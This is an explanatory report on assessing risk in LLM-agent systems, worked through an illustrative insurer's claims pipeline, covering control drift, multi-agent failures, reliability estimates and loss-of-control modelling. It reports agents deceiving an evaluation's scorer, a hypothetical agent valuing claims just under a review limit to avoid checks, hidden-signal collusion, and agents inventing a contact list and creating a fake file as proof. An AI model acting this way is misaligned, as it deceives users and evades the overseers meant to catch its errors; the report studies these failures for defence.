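Controls can drift in correlated ways when one set of policies governs the developer, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors. Over several months, staff may grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have found nothing, and leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of code grows. These decisions respond to the same pressures and all reduce safety margins, so safeguards that used to catch problems the others missed begin to let the same problems through.

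Upgrading the model can open a gap overnight, because the agent's behaviour may change while the monitoring is still based on the previous model. The insurer would face this gap if the supplier replaced the model behind the assessment agent and the new model flagged fewer claims for reasons nobody had studied.

Code that the agent writes enters the codebase, which the agent reads before its next task. Over time, its work also shapes the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge what is normal. A mistake it makes consistently can therefore become part of the standard that reviewers would use to catch it. The same could happen at the insurer if the assessment agent compared each claim with settled claims that it had valued itself.

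**An explanation can anchor reviewers.** The agent submits its code with a rationale, and a reviewer who reads the rationale first tends to check whether the code fits it. Carlucci and colleagues think this affects careful reviewers too, because haste is not the cause, but they have no measurements of the effect's strength. The insurer could reduce its exposure by having reviewers value a claim before they see the agent's figure.

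Late monitoring makes these patterns harder to stop. In the public descriptions that Carlucci and colleagues used, monitoring happens after an agent's session ends, so a warning may arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code.

They discarded two other patterns. In one, data leaked as a side effect of ordinary work, which was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. The other was a routine software-quality problem. This filtering was necessary because a language model had helped suggest the candidates. The four remaining patterns are still hypotheses about real companies.

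### Drift in the claims pipeline

The illustrative insurer handles 10,000 claims a month. Of these, 3,000 are large enough to need a reviewer's check, and the reviewers can do 4,000 checks a month. Suppose the business grows by 5% a month while the share of large claims and the number of reviewers stay the same.

The reviewers' capacity for flagged claims starts to shrink at once. After six months, there are about 13,400 claims a month, of which 4,020 exceed the limit. Large claims alone now outnumber the available checks by 20, which a little overtime can easily cover. A little over 14 months after the start, the volume has doubled to 20,000 claims a month, including 6,000 large ones, but the reviewers can still fully check only 4,000.

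If N is the number of claims, e the share that the insurer sends to reviewers and C the number they can check, the share of those claims left without a full check is

1 − C / (e × N), whenever e × N is greater than C.

Here that is 1 − 4,000 / 6,000, or one third. If the insurer insists on full checks, the queue grows by 2,000 claims every month. If it releases those claims to meet due dates, it pays a third of its large claims unchecked. The reviewers could instead check all 6,000 in the same hours, but they would have to cut each check from 30 minutes to 20.

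The insurer will probably mix these responses. Reviewers shorten their checks, a team leader tells the agents to flag only the clearest problems, and the operations manager raises the limit to $3,000. Suppose the higher limit cuts the number of large claims to 4,000. The queue is under control again, but 16,000 claims a month now go through without human review, compared with up to 7,000 at the start.

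The effects combine when a customer claims $2,800 with only their own estimate as evidence. In the first month, the claim would have gone to a reviewer with half an hour to notice the missing invoice. Now it falls below the limit, the agents no longer flag it, and the insurer pays. No component has failed. The agents followed their instructions, the reviewers did as many checks as they could, and the manager had the authority to change the limit.

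Raising the limit also changes the result of the earlier STPA. The retry loop that could send 600 duplicate payments in half an hour could now cost $1.8 million instead of $1.2 million. To keep the loss within $80,000, someone or something would have to stop the payments in 80 seconds instead of two minutes. A manager concerned only with the review queue would have no reason to make that calculation.

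Claimants who receive too much seldom complain, so a year with few complaints is weak evidence that overpayments are rare. Barkett and colleagues recommend that an organisation treat past success as a precedent and demand fresh evidence of safety for each more capable system. The insurer could apply the same rule to growth and require a new justification for its review arrangements when volume passes 13,333 claims a month, the point at which large claims use up all the reviewers' time. It could see from its regular operating figures whether it was nearing that volume.

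### Imagined work and hostile agents

Hollnagel distinguishes work as managers imagine it from work as people actually do it, and FRAM is mainly a method for studying work as people do it. Analysts are supposed to interview the people involved and visit the workplace. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so their model describes work as imagined and cannot be used to judge how severe any drift is.

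FRAM is also more qualitative than quantitative, since there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. The insurer could calculate its shortage of checks because reviewers' capacity is easy to count, but it would need a sample of real reviews to learn how many errors a 20-minute check misses that a 30-minute check would catch.

A more serious limit is that FRAM assumes people and systems are trying to produce an acceptable result under imperfect conditions. That assumption fits the staff who let OpenAI's July evaluation continue despite warnings, but not the agents that were trying to deceive the evaluation's scorer. Carlucci and colleagues accept that the method does not cover agents that adapt their behaviour to evade monitoring.

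This would matter to the insurer if training had rewarded the assessment agent for closing files quickly and the agent had learned to value claims just below the review limit. Fewer claims would reach the reviewers, and an analyst using FRAM could mistake the smaller backlog for an improvement. To detect the problem, the insurer would have to compare the agent's valuations near the limit with independent ones.

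## Finding failures that arise between agents

An assessor could check the assessment agent against independent valuations, test the intake and payment agents in a similar way, and find all three satisfactory. The pipeline could still overpay if one agent copies a claimant's estimate into the case file and the next treats it as a verified amount. To find such a failure, the assessor has to run the agents together. They then have to check whether the interaction between the agents caused it, because the remedy is different if one agent would have made the same mistake alone.

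### How agents in one organisation fail together

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six failure modes for agents that a single organisation controls. Its examples are invented, though there is separate evidence for some of the mechanisms.

In a cascading failure, one agent makes an error and the others build on it. A language model can be expert at a hard task and poor at an easier one, so the error may come from an agent that people consider reliable. Suppose a manufacturer's forecasting agent analyses market trends well but misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of lorries. A person receiving that forecast might have questioned it, but agents tend to accept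 what other agents give them. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Miscommunication can cause harm even when every statement is true. Suppose an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. They all switch on their appliances and overload the substation. Agents may also invent a missing detail instead of asking for it. The 2026 report cites a finding that miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems.

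Agents built on the same model can have the same blind spots. If a bank runs five fraud-detection agents on one model, a fraud that the model misses will get past all five, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the payment is legitimate. Using different models may help less than expected. Reid and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three equally likely wrong answers, independent errors would match only a third of the time.

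Conformity also produces false agreement, but it requires the agents to see each other's answers. Developers train language models to be agreeable, and each agent that accepts a claim makes the next more likely to accept it. In the 2025 report's example, a panel of agents is planning how to sell a new product. One agent argues early for social media, the others agree, and none of them considers the trade shows where the customers are. An assessor can distinguish the two causes by asking each agent for an answer before the discussion starts. An error that all the agents make at that stage comes from a shared blind spot, while one that spreads during the discussion suggests conformity.

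To measure how much a group's answers vary, Reid and colleagues suggest information entropy, among other measures:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents that give answer i. If all five fraud agents call a payment honest, H is 0. If they split three to two, it is about 0.97. A value of 0 is no cause for alarm on an ordinary payment, since all five ought to agree. The measure is more useful on test cases where the assessor knows the right answer, such as new kinds of fraud, because there the assessor can see whether the agents agree on a wrong one.

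The fifth failure mode is a poor model of other agents' knowledge, goals or next actions. For example, a shop's forecasting agent predicts that demand for old games consoles will rise by 300%. The stock agent orders a huge number, assuming prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive. In STPA's terms, the stock and pricing agents each have a process model that leaves out the other's next command.

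Agents may also have partly conflicting goals, even if they have the same owner. Suppose a purchasing agent's target is to keep products in stock and a finance agent's is to limit the cash tied up in unsold goods. The finance agent delays orders, so the purchasing agent marks them all as urgent. The finance agent then requires the finance director to approve any order above $10,000, so the purchasing agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. As a result, the company loses its bulk discounts. Each agent is pursuing the target it was given, so testing either one against that target would reveal nothing wrong.

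A real case in the 2026 report combines several of these problems. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from different companies work together, in mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. The agents ran on different models, but this diversity did not prevent the error from spreading. The false belief also persisted because of the file, without anyone having to repeat it.

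### When the agents answer to different organisations

Reid and colleagues refer to work by Hammond and colleagues (2025) for the problems that arise when agents have different goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate at somebody else's expense. The division is useful because more cooperation between the agents would help with miscoordination and conflict but would make collusion worse.

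When agents belong to different organisations, miscoordination is harder to find and conflict becomes normal. Reid and colleagues describe agents that misstate their position in a negotiation, or build trust and then break a promise when the stakes are highest. Agents can also exhaust a resource they all need. In the GovSim simulations by Piatti and colleagues, language-model agents with neutral instructions shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery, and usually depleted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

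Collusion can take three forms. Agents may openly discuss how to keep prices high, hide signals in their choice of words or the timing of their bids, or arrive at high prices just by watching each other. Monitoring messages can reveal open discussion but cannot detect agents that only watch, because they send none. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, which found that in local markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms had no direct way to communicate. These algorithms were not language models, but agents that set prices could behave the same way.

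A company whose agents collude usually gains from it, so its own monitoring is a weak safeguard. The marketplace operator is better placed to notice that supposedly independent sellers keep raising their prices together. Similarly, each repair shop's invoice might look reasonable to the insurer in our example, which would see collusion only by comparing many invoices over time.

Large numbers of agents can also destabilise a market without conflict or collusion. If thousands of shopping agents react to the same small price cut, they may all switch to one seller, drive up its price, and then leave together for the next. Algorithmic trading contributed to a similar feedback loop in the American stock market in 2010 that temporarily erased about $1 trillion in value. This failure does not fit neatly under any of the three headings, because it can happen without any agent considering the others.

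In the open environment, an organisation may not know how many parties it is dealing with. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners. An agent that judges a stranger by the number of good reviews could therefore be counting one party many times. Likewise, the insurer could receive fifty plausible claims from a single source. It would have to look for links between the claims, because if it checked each one separately, they would appear to come from fifty different claimants.

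Agents may also be unable to tell a mistake from sabotage. In WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, the agents assigned to deceive won 70% of games. Reid and colleagues describe Werewolf as roughly balanced for competent human players.

Other concerns in the 2026 report are more speculative. Agents with good reputations could attract more business, which would improve their reputations further regardless of the quality of their work. Populations of agents might also acquire abilities or goals that no single agent has. Simulated populations have developed shared conventions and biases that nobody gave them, but these are far less serious than a dangerous ability. No infrastructure yet exists for monitoring such populations in the open environment.

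### Where influence passes between agents

A list of failure modes tells an assessor what to look for, but not where in a particular system to look. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, identify six interfaces through which one participant can affect another. In the claims pipeline, they would look like this:

| Interface | What happens there | Illustrative example |
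|---|---|---|
| Admission | Data, users or new agents enter the system | The intake agent reads a claimant's documents |
| Message transfer | One participant sends information to another | None, because the agents do not message each other |
| Stored state | A participant writes something that affects another later | The intake agent enters an amount in the case file |
| Authority and action | Information leads a participant to use a permission | The payment agent sends the amount that the case file shows |
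| Collective decision | Separate outputs become one decision | A small claim skips review because neither agent flagged it |
| Detection and intervention | Somebody observes the system and can stop it | The monitor reports and the manager stops payments |

An assessor who looked only for messages would conclude that the insurer's agents do not interact. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also communicated through stored state, by leaving messages in a software repository.

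To trace a failure, the assessor follows the influence from where it enters the system, through each interface, to the loss. Yang and colleagues developed this method for attacks, so they also record the attacker's position, which may be outside the system, at a user's account, inside one of the agents or in the shared infrastructure. In their main example, outside content enters a system, trusted agents pass it on, and it reaches an agent with permission to run code or send email. Each step may look legitimate to the agent that takes it. The problem becomes visible only when someone compares the final action with the source of the instruction and what that source had authority to order.

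The same method works for an honest mistake, with the first wrong entry in place of the attacker. The assessor draws a graph of events, such as reading a document or setting an amount, with arrows showing that one event supplied data to another, triggered it or gave it authority. But an arrow from the case file to the assessment agent shows only that the agent read the entry. The agent might have reached the same amount from the policy records. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the path by replaying the run under controlled conditions or removing one part of it. The insurer could correct the entry, keep everything else the same, and see whether the amount changes.

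A trace should continue after somebody stops the original cause, because wrong information may remain in memory, documents or agents that another agent has started. In the AI Village, correcting o3 would not have removed the empty file. Yang and colleagues find that researchers have studied recovery from such effects much less than how harm spreads.

### Removing the interaction

A failure in a system with several agents may have nothing to do with there being several. Yang and colleagues propose to remove the relation between the participants and see whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. They distinguish four kinds of effect:

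| Effect | What happens without the interaction | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays about the same | An agent misreads a blurred invoice whether it works alone or not |
| Interaction-amplified | The failure can still happen, but it is less likely or does less harm | One agent's wrong figure misleads three others |
| Composition-induced | The failure disappears | "Stable" is accurate until another agent reads it as "repaired" |
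| Structurally multi-agent | The question no longer makes sense | Two sellers' agents collude |

Collusion needs a different comparison, because it always disappears when only one seller is left, whatever caused it. The assessor instead has to keep both sellers and change how they interact, for example by delaying when each sees the other's prices. If prices then fall, quick access to that information probably helped keep them high.

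Cutting off all messages between the five fraud agents would be a misleading test. Each agent would still miss the new scheme, so the failure would look inherited. That is accurate for each agent, but the bank was relying on five independent opinions, and independence is a property of the group. To test for independence, the assessor should keep the vote and replace some of the models. The insurer, which relies on two agents to flag doubtful claims, has a smaller version of this problem. The second agent adds little if it overlooks the same claims as the first.

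Reid and colleagues cite a debate experiment in which adding one persuasive, adversarial agent to a group reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer. Comparing the group before and after the agent joined shows that its presence does harm. To find out how much of the harm comes from persuasion, an experimenter could leave the agent in the group but hide its arguments from the others. Any remaining loss of accuracy would come from counting its vote.

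Even a well-chosen comparison may change more than how the agents interact. Replacing three specialised agents with one also changes the instructions, the amount of text the model has to handle, and how permissions are assigned. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to vary one feature at a time where possible, and otherwise to report which features changed together.

None of the four labels describes an interaction that makes a system safer, although Yang and colleagues say such interactions can occur. In the pipeline that Barrak studied, for example, later agents corrected a few errors. Those corrections were a benefit of having several agents, but the net effect also depends on how many errors the later agents introduced. An assessor should be prepared for the single agent to do worse than the multi-agent system.

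### What published evaluations compare

Few researchers make the comparison that the test requires. Among the 197 works, Yang and colleagues found 44 whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. They divided these by the kind of effect under study, and some works belong to both groups:

| Kind of effect | Works | Works with a suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent could show the same failure | 21 | 6 compare with a single agent |
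| No meaningful single-agent version exists | 36 | 12 vary the relation between the agents |

The other 15 works in the first group show that an attack succeeds against a system of several agents, but not whether it would have succeeded against one. A reader therefore cannot tell whether interaction between the agents mattered. The 12 works in the second group include MESA, which removes or masks individual links between agents.

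The results are also hard to combine because the thirteen works that calculate an "attack success rate" count different things. Suppose a harmful instruction reaches six agents out of ten before a safeguard stops it. The success rate is 60% if one counts agents, but 0% if one counts runs that end in harm. An assessor who finds such a figure in a supplier's documents needs to ask what the supplier counted and out of how many.

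Most evaluations do not analyse failures in enough detail to explain them, and better records would help. Twenty of the 44 works recorded the full sequence of events, but only one of these also reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. The evidence is weakest for the open environment, because none of the works studied what happens when unfamiliar agents join and leave. In 42 works, the set of agents was fixed in advance. In the other two, agents could start further agents, but only under a single administrator.

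The audit concerns security, and nearly all the works test an attack or another security failure. Of the 197 works in the wider collection, 115 had passed peer review or received at least ten citations, and the other 82 were newer or less established. The insurer therefore can't use this literature to estimate how often one well-meaning agent misleads another, and has to run its own test.

### An error that passes from intake to assessment

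Suppose the insurer selects 200 old claims that had no invoice and in which the claimant's estimate later proved too high. All are below $2,000, so a reviewer would see them only if an agent flagged them. A test copy of the pipeline processes the claims and overpays 60 of them.

The insurer can't remove the interaction by switching off the intake agent, because the assessment agent would then have an empty case file and could not value anything. The comparison needs a single agent that does both jobs. It should run on the same model and receive the claimants' documents, the policy records and the instructions of both agents. The result would guide the insurer as follows:

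| Claims the single agent overpays | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 | The error is inherited | Correct the instructions or change the model |
| 20 | The handoff makes the error three times as common | Correct the handoff, then deal with the errors that remain |
| None | The error arises from the combination | Correct the handoff |
| 90 | Having two agents prevents some errors | Keep both agents and look for the cause of the remaining 60 |

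Agents can respond differently to the same input, so the insurer should run each claim several times. Otherwise it might mistake a random difference for an effect of the handoff.

The single agent differs from the pipeline in more than one way, because it can see the claimant's documents while it sets the amount. In a second, more precise comparison, the insurer keeps both agents, adds a field to the case file that records whether the amount comes from an invoice or from the claimant, and instructs the assessment agent to check that field. If overpayments fall from 60 to 5, the missing information about the source probably caused most of the original 60.

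The result would also qualify the common recommendation to use structured handoffs, in which agents fill in set fields instead of writing free text. Reid and colleagues rank these handoffs among the most effective safeguards. The intake agent already fills in a set field, but a program that checked only whether the field was complete would accept the claimant's estimate. Structured handoffs help only if their fields include the information the next agent needs.

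The insurer should also find out how far a single error can spread. For the manufacturer, Reid and colleagues suggest inserting the misread sales figure into a simulation, adding up the resulting costs, and measuring how long a manager takes to trace them to their source. The insurer could change a repair bill of $180 to $1,800 in a test case file. If the pipeline paid the claim, it would overpay by $1,620. If the assessment agent also used settled claims as a guide, and as a result valued 20 later claims $81 too high, the loss would double:

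(1,620 + 20 × 81) / 1,620 = 2.

The size of the inserted error affects whether a person reviews the claim. If the insurer changed a bill of $1,450 to $14,500, the claim would exceed the review limit and a person would check it against the documents. The smaller error would go through without review. A tester who tried only large errors would therefore overestimate how well the reviewers protect the insurer.

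## Estimating how often the system fails

The insurer's test pipeline overpaid 60 of 200 claims, but the insurer had picked claims that were likely to go wrong. To estimate how many claims the pipeline will overpay in an ordinary month, an assessor has to measure how often each part fails on ordinary work and then combine the results. This is feasible for failures that happen often enough to count, but much harder for events that have never happened.

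### From single steps to a whole task

Suppose an agent completes a task in 20 steps, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the probability that the whole task succeeds is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

An agent that rarely fails at any one step would therefore fail at almost one task in five.

Failures are independent if a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. Real failures often cluster, because one problem, such as a badly scanned document, can cause trouble at every step. If an agent takes 20 steps and each succeeds on 99% of tasks, the agent could complete anywhere between 80% and 99% of tasks. It would complete 99% if the same 1% of tasks caused all the failures, and 80% if no task had more than one failure, because the failures would then be spread over 20 × 1% = 20% of tasks.

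Agents and people also correct some errors. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, each step leaves an uncorrected error only 0.5% of the time, and the task succeeds with probability 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. But checking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, so an assessor should not assume that it always helps.

Running the whole task a few hundred times and counting the failures is better than using the formula, if that is affordable. The formula is still useful for setting targets. To complete 99% of its 20-step tasks under the same two assumptions, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time.

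### When two checks miss the same claim

Steps in a chain spoil fewer tasks if they fail on the same ones, but such coinciding failures do harm when one part is supposed to catch what another misses.

Suppose 200 of the small claims the insurer receives each month are bad, meaning it should not pay them as submitted. The intake agent and the assessment agent each miss 5% of them. A reviewer sees a small claim if either agent flags it, so a bad claim gets through only if both agents miss it. If the agents fail independently, the probability that both miss a bad claim is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. That is an average of 0.5 claims a month, compared with 10 if the insurer relied on one agent.

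However, both agents depend on the same documents, and a skilful forgery may fool them both. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can also share blind spots. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components fail together for one shared reason. They often estimate such failures with the beta-factor method, which Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply to language-model agents in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. The method divides each agent's failures into independent failures and those with a shared cause, which defeats all the agents at once.

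Let q be the share of bad claims that each agent misses, and γ the fraction of those misses that have a shared cause. The probability that a shared cause defeats both agents is c = γq. When no shared cause is present, each agent still misses a claim with probability r = (q − c) / (1 − c). The probability that both miss it is then

P = c + (1 − c) × r².

If a fifth of the misses have a shared cause, the steps are:

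- c = 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01
- r = (0.05 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0404
- P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² ≈ 0.0116

About 1.16% of the bad claims get through, or 2.3 a month, which is more than four times the figure for independent agents. The shared cause accounts for 2 of the 2.3, so the insurer would gain little by reducing the errors that each agent makes on its own.

The insurer does not know γ, but it can run both agents on old claims that it knows to be bad and count how many they both miss. A test on 200 claims would be too small, because even if a fifth of the agents' misses had a shared cause, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no joint misses. In a test on 2,000 claims, the insurer would expect about 5 joint misses if the agents were independent and 23 if a fifth of their misses had a shared cause, so it would be unlikely to confuse the two cases.

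The software that sends flagged claims to reviewers can also fail. If it loses the flags on 1% of claims, the probability that a bad claim gets through rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0116 ≈ 0.0215, or 4.3 bad claims a month. Even if both agents flagged every bad claim, 2 a month would still get through because of the software.

### The mix of cases and the range of the estimate

A system's failure rate also depends on the tasks people give it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) borrows from software engineering the idea of an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input that a system receives in real use. The paper defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without failing, given such a profile. A benchmark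 score does not measure this probability, because the benchmark may contain a different mix of tasks.

Suppose that 1% of the insurer's claims resemble those in its test, with no invoice and an estimate that is too high, and that the pipeline overpays 30% of these. Suppose it also overpays 0.2% of all other claims. To get the overall rate, the assessor multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of the claims and adds the results:

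0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.002 ≈ 0.005.

The insurer should expect about 50 overpayments per 10,000 claims. If storms raised the share of difficult claims to 3%, the expected number would rise to about 109, even with the same agents.

Each of these rates is an estimate from limited data. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, a belief about the rate before seeing the data, and updates it. With little data, the choice of prior can matter a good deal, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a range of priors and report the range of results. In their example, someone flips a coin ten times and gets three heads. The prior works like some extra, imaginary flips. If the assessor allows for one to three imaginary heads and one to three imaginary tails, the estimated probability of heads runs from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which does not follow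 from the priors it states.)

Tunctürk and colleagues treat the usage profile similarly. If m of the M inputs in a log belong to a group, they put the group's expected share between m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s), where s is the weight of the prior. With s = 2, one difficult claim in a log of 100 gives a range of about 1.0% to 2.9%. These ranges show how much the estimate depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. They do not include chance variation in which cases were logged, so the real uncertainty is larger.

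Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that the model starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. They say that agents break this assumption when memory or tool use links their tasks, and that such agents need a different kind of model. The insurer could use the method if its agents handled every claim separately, but not if the assessment agent used settled claims as a guide.

### Does a vote among three models help?

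Tunctürk and colleagues extend this method to systems of several agents. They estimate a range for each agent's failure rate, write down which combinations of failures would make the system fail, and calculate a range for the whole. They include the possibility that the rule for combining the answers fails. If V is the probability that the voting step itself fails, and Φ is the probability that at least two of three agents fail, the system fails with probability

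V + (1 − V) × Φ.

If V is 1%, adding more agents cannot bring the system's failure rate below 1%. A person who settles disagreements would enter the calculation the same way, as another component that can fail.

They tried the method on a pipeline that looks up a chemical and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. One agent finds the agency's web page, another turns it into images, and a third reads the images. They tested only the third agent, using saved pages, and compared three versions of it, each built on a different model. In the voting system, all three versions read the same page, and the voter keeps each hazard statement that at least two of them report. An answer counts as correct only if it contains exactly the statements on the agency's list.

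Each model read the pages for nine substances ten times. Three calls failed because of server errors, leaving 267 valid calls. For the overall rates, Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of real requests would concern substances with one hazard statement and 80% substances with several, and that the voting step fails once in 1,000 times.

| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure probability |
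|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.0361 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.0822 to 0.1263 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.3390 to 0.3769 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 0.0357 to 0.0620 |
| Vote, estimated from the actual votes | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.0120 to 0.0499 |

The calculated range for the vote lies almost entirely above the range for GPT-5-mini alone. The two weaker models can outvote the strongest when they fail together, so adding them may make the system worse than its best member. The vote was still much better than either weaker model. It would give some protection against a bad choice to a team that had to choose a model without testing, but there would be little reason to prefer it after testing all three.

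Tunctürk and colleagues count any two failed models as a failure of the system, which can overstate the risk but not understate it, as long as all three models answer. The voter decides on each hazard statement separately, so if one model omits one statement and another omits a different one, both statements still get two votes and the answer is correct.

This approximation does not explain why the range estimated from the actual votes is lower, because the vote would have lost a statement if Gemini and Qwen had failed on the same run. When Gemini failed, it returned no statements, and when Qwen failed, it left one out. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on about three of the 70 runs, since 10% of 43% is about 4%, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others, and with seven substances there is a 4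 in 7 chance of no overlap even if the failures are unrelated. The lower range is therefore weak evidence that the models' failures coincide less often than they would by chance.

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models. It failed once, on acetone, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them had omitted a statement. The calculation did not include this fallback, so it underestimated the risk in such cases. An assessor who asked only how often each model misreads a page would have missed the cause of this failure.

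Tunctürk and colleagues also check the effect of common causes, and find that raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the upper end of the vote's range only from 0.0620 to 0.0723. This check can understate the effect, because their formula counts only causes that make all three models fail. Such causes can be no more common than the failures of the best model, which hardly ever fails. But the vote can also fail when a cause affects only the two weaker models. If Qwen had failed whenever Gemini did, the vote would have failed on about 10% of the runs with several statements, instead of the 4% expected from independent failures.

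The sample is also very small. Ten readings of the same page are not ten independent tests, so the effective number of tests is between 9 and 267. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range widened to 0.0038–0.3351 for the best model and 0.0484–0.4066 for the vote. These ranges overlap too much to tell which is more reliable. The substances were not a random sample, and the models may have known the answers from training, since the agency's lists are public.

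Voting may perform better elsewhere, but the study shows that a team has to compare a vote with its best single agent and test what happens when one agent does not answer.

### Events too rare to count

Failure counts can mislead when the worst events are rare. In the claims pipeline, 2.3 bad claims a month cost the insurer at most $4,600. The retry loop that sends duplicate payments could cost $1.2 million in half an hour. If that happened once in 20 years, it would cost an average of $5,000 a month, more than the bad claims. But at that rate, an insurer would probably not see it in five years of running the pipeline. After five years without such an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is still 45% a year.

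Other industries estimate the likelihood of rare events by breaking them into parts. In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers work out which sequences of failures could damage a reactor's core and combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt this approach in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They point out that a neural network cannot be divided into components with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in ways nobody has anticipated. They therefore ask assessors to choose between broad bands of likelihood, most of them covering a factor of ten, instead of giving exact probabilities.

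The assessor writes out a scenario that leads from a feature of the system to a harm, then estimates how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. For misuse, the steps might be that the system has a dangerous capability, that somebody misuses it, and that harm follows. If each step has a chance of 1 in 10, the whole scenario has a chance of 1 in 1,000. But if each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 27,000 to about 1 in 37, a range of nearly three bands.

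Severity has its own scale of six levels, which, measured in deaths, start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million. A table combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a chance of at least 1 in 10 of causing one or more deaths is level 4, and so is a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of causing 40,000 or more. The lowest level of financial damage starts at $10 million, which is too high to include the insurer's retry loop, so a deployer of that size needs its own scale.

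When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the framework keeps the highest estimate that someone can justify, and its summary shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious risk, but it also means the result is not a forecast of how often harm will occur.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, try to quantify risk in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They multiply the number of times per year that a sequence of events begins by the probability that it runs to the end and by the harm that results. For a cyberattack, they first use past attacks and incident reports to estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts how the values would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark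 problem but nothing harder. They repeat the question for harder problems to link benchmark scores to expected damage.

The experts give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. They discuss their answers and then revise them. A computer draws values from the resulting distributions many times to produce a range for the yearly damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method with nine cybersecurity experts. A single risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from each expert.

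As a check, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified, and he objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can spot an implausible number in a familiar field. However, the test involved only one person, and it does not show that the other nine numbers were right.

The method is also likely to understate the total risk. Murray and colleagues say their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome and omit much of the variation between outcomes, so the ranges may miss disasters far larger than the average. They recommend modelling such disasters separately. They also estimate the number of attackers independently of the chance of success, although an easier attack will probably attract more people. Suppose there are equal chances of 10 attempts that succeed 1% of the time and 190 attempts that succeed 19% of the time.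 Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 100 × 10% = 10 successful attacks, but the correct average is (0.1 + 36.1) / 2, or about 18.

### The objection from loss of control

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control over AI systems, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. They acknowledge that their baseline step applies differently to loss of control, which cannot happen in a world without AI.

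Carlucci and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental. Analysts of cyberattacks have a standard list of the steps attackers take and decades of records. But for loss of control, there is no agreed way to divide the path to disaster into steps, there has been no catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, and tests of whether a model is inclined to escape control are too immature to supply the missing numbers. They conclude that every stage of the calculation fails, so they chose qualitative methods such as STPA.

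It is possible in principle to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Nuclear engineers did this for accidents, using failure rates for the parts and a good understanding of how the parts combined. An assessor of AI agents has neither, so the objection is strongest when the agreed steps and the event record are both missing.

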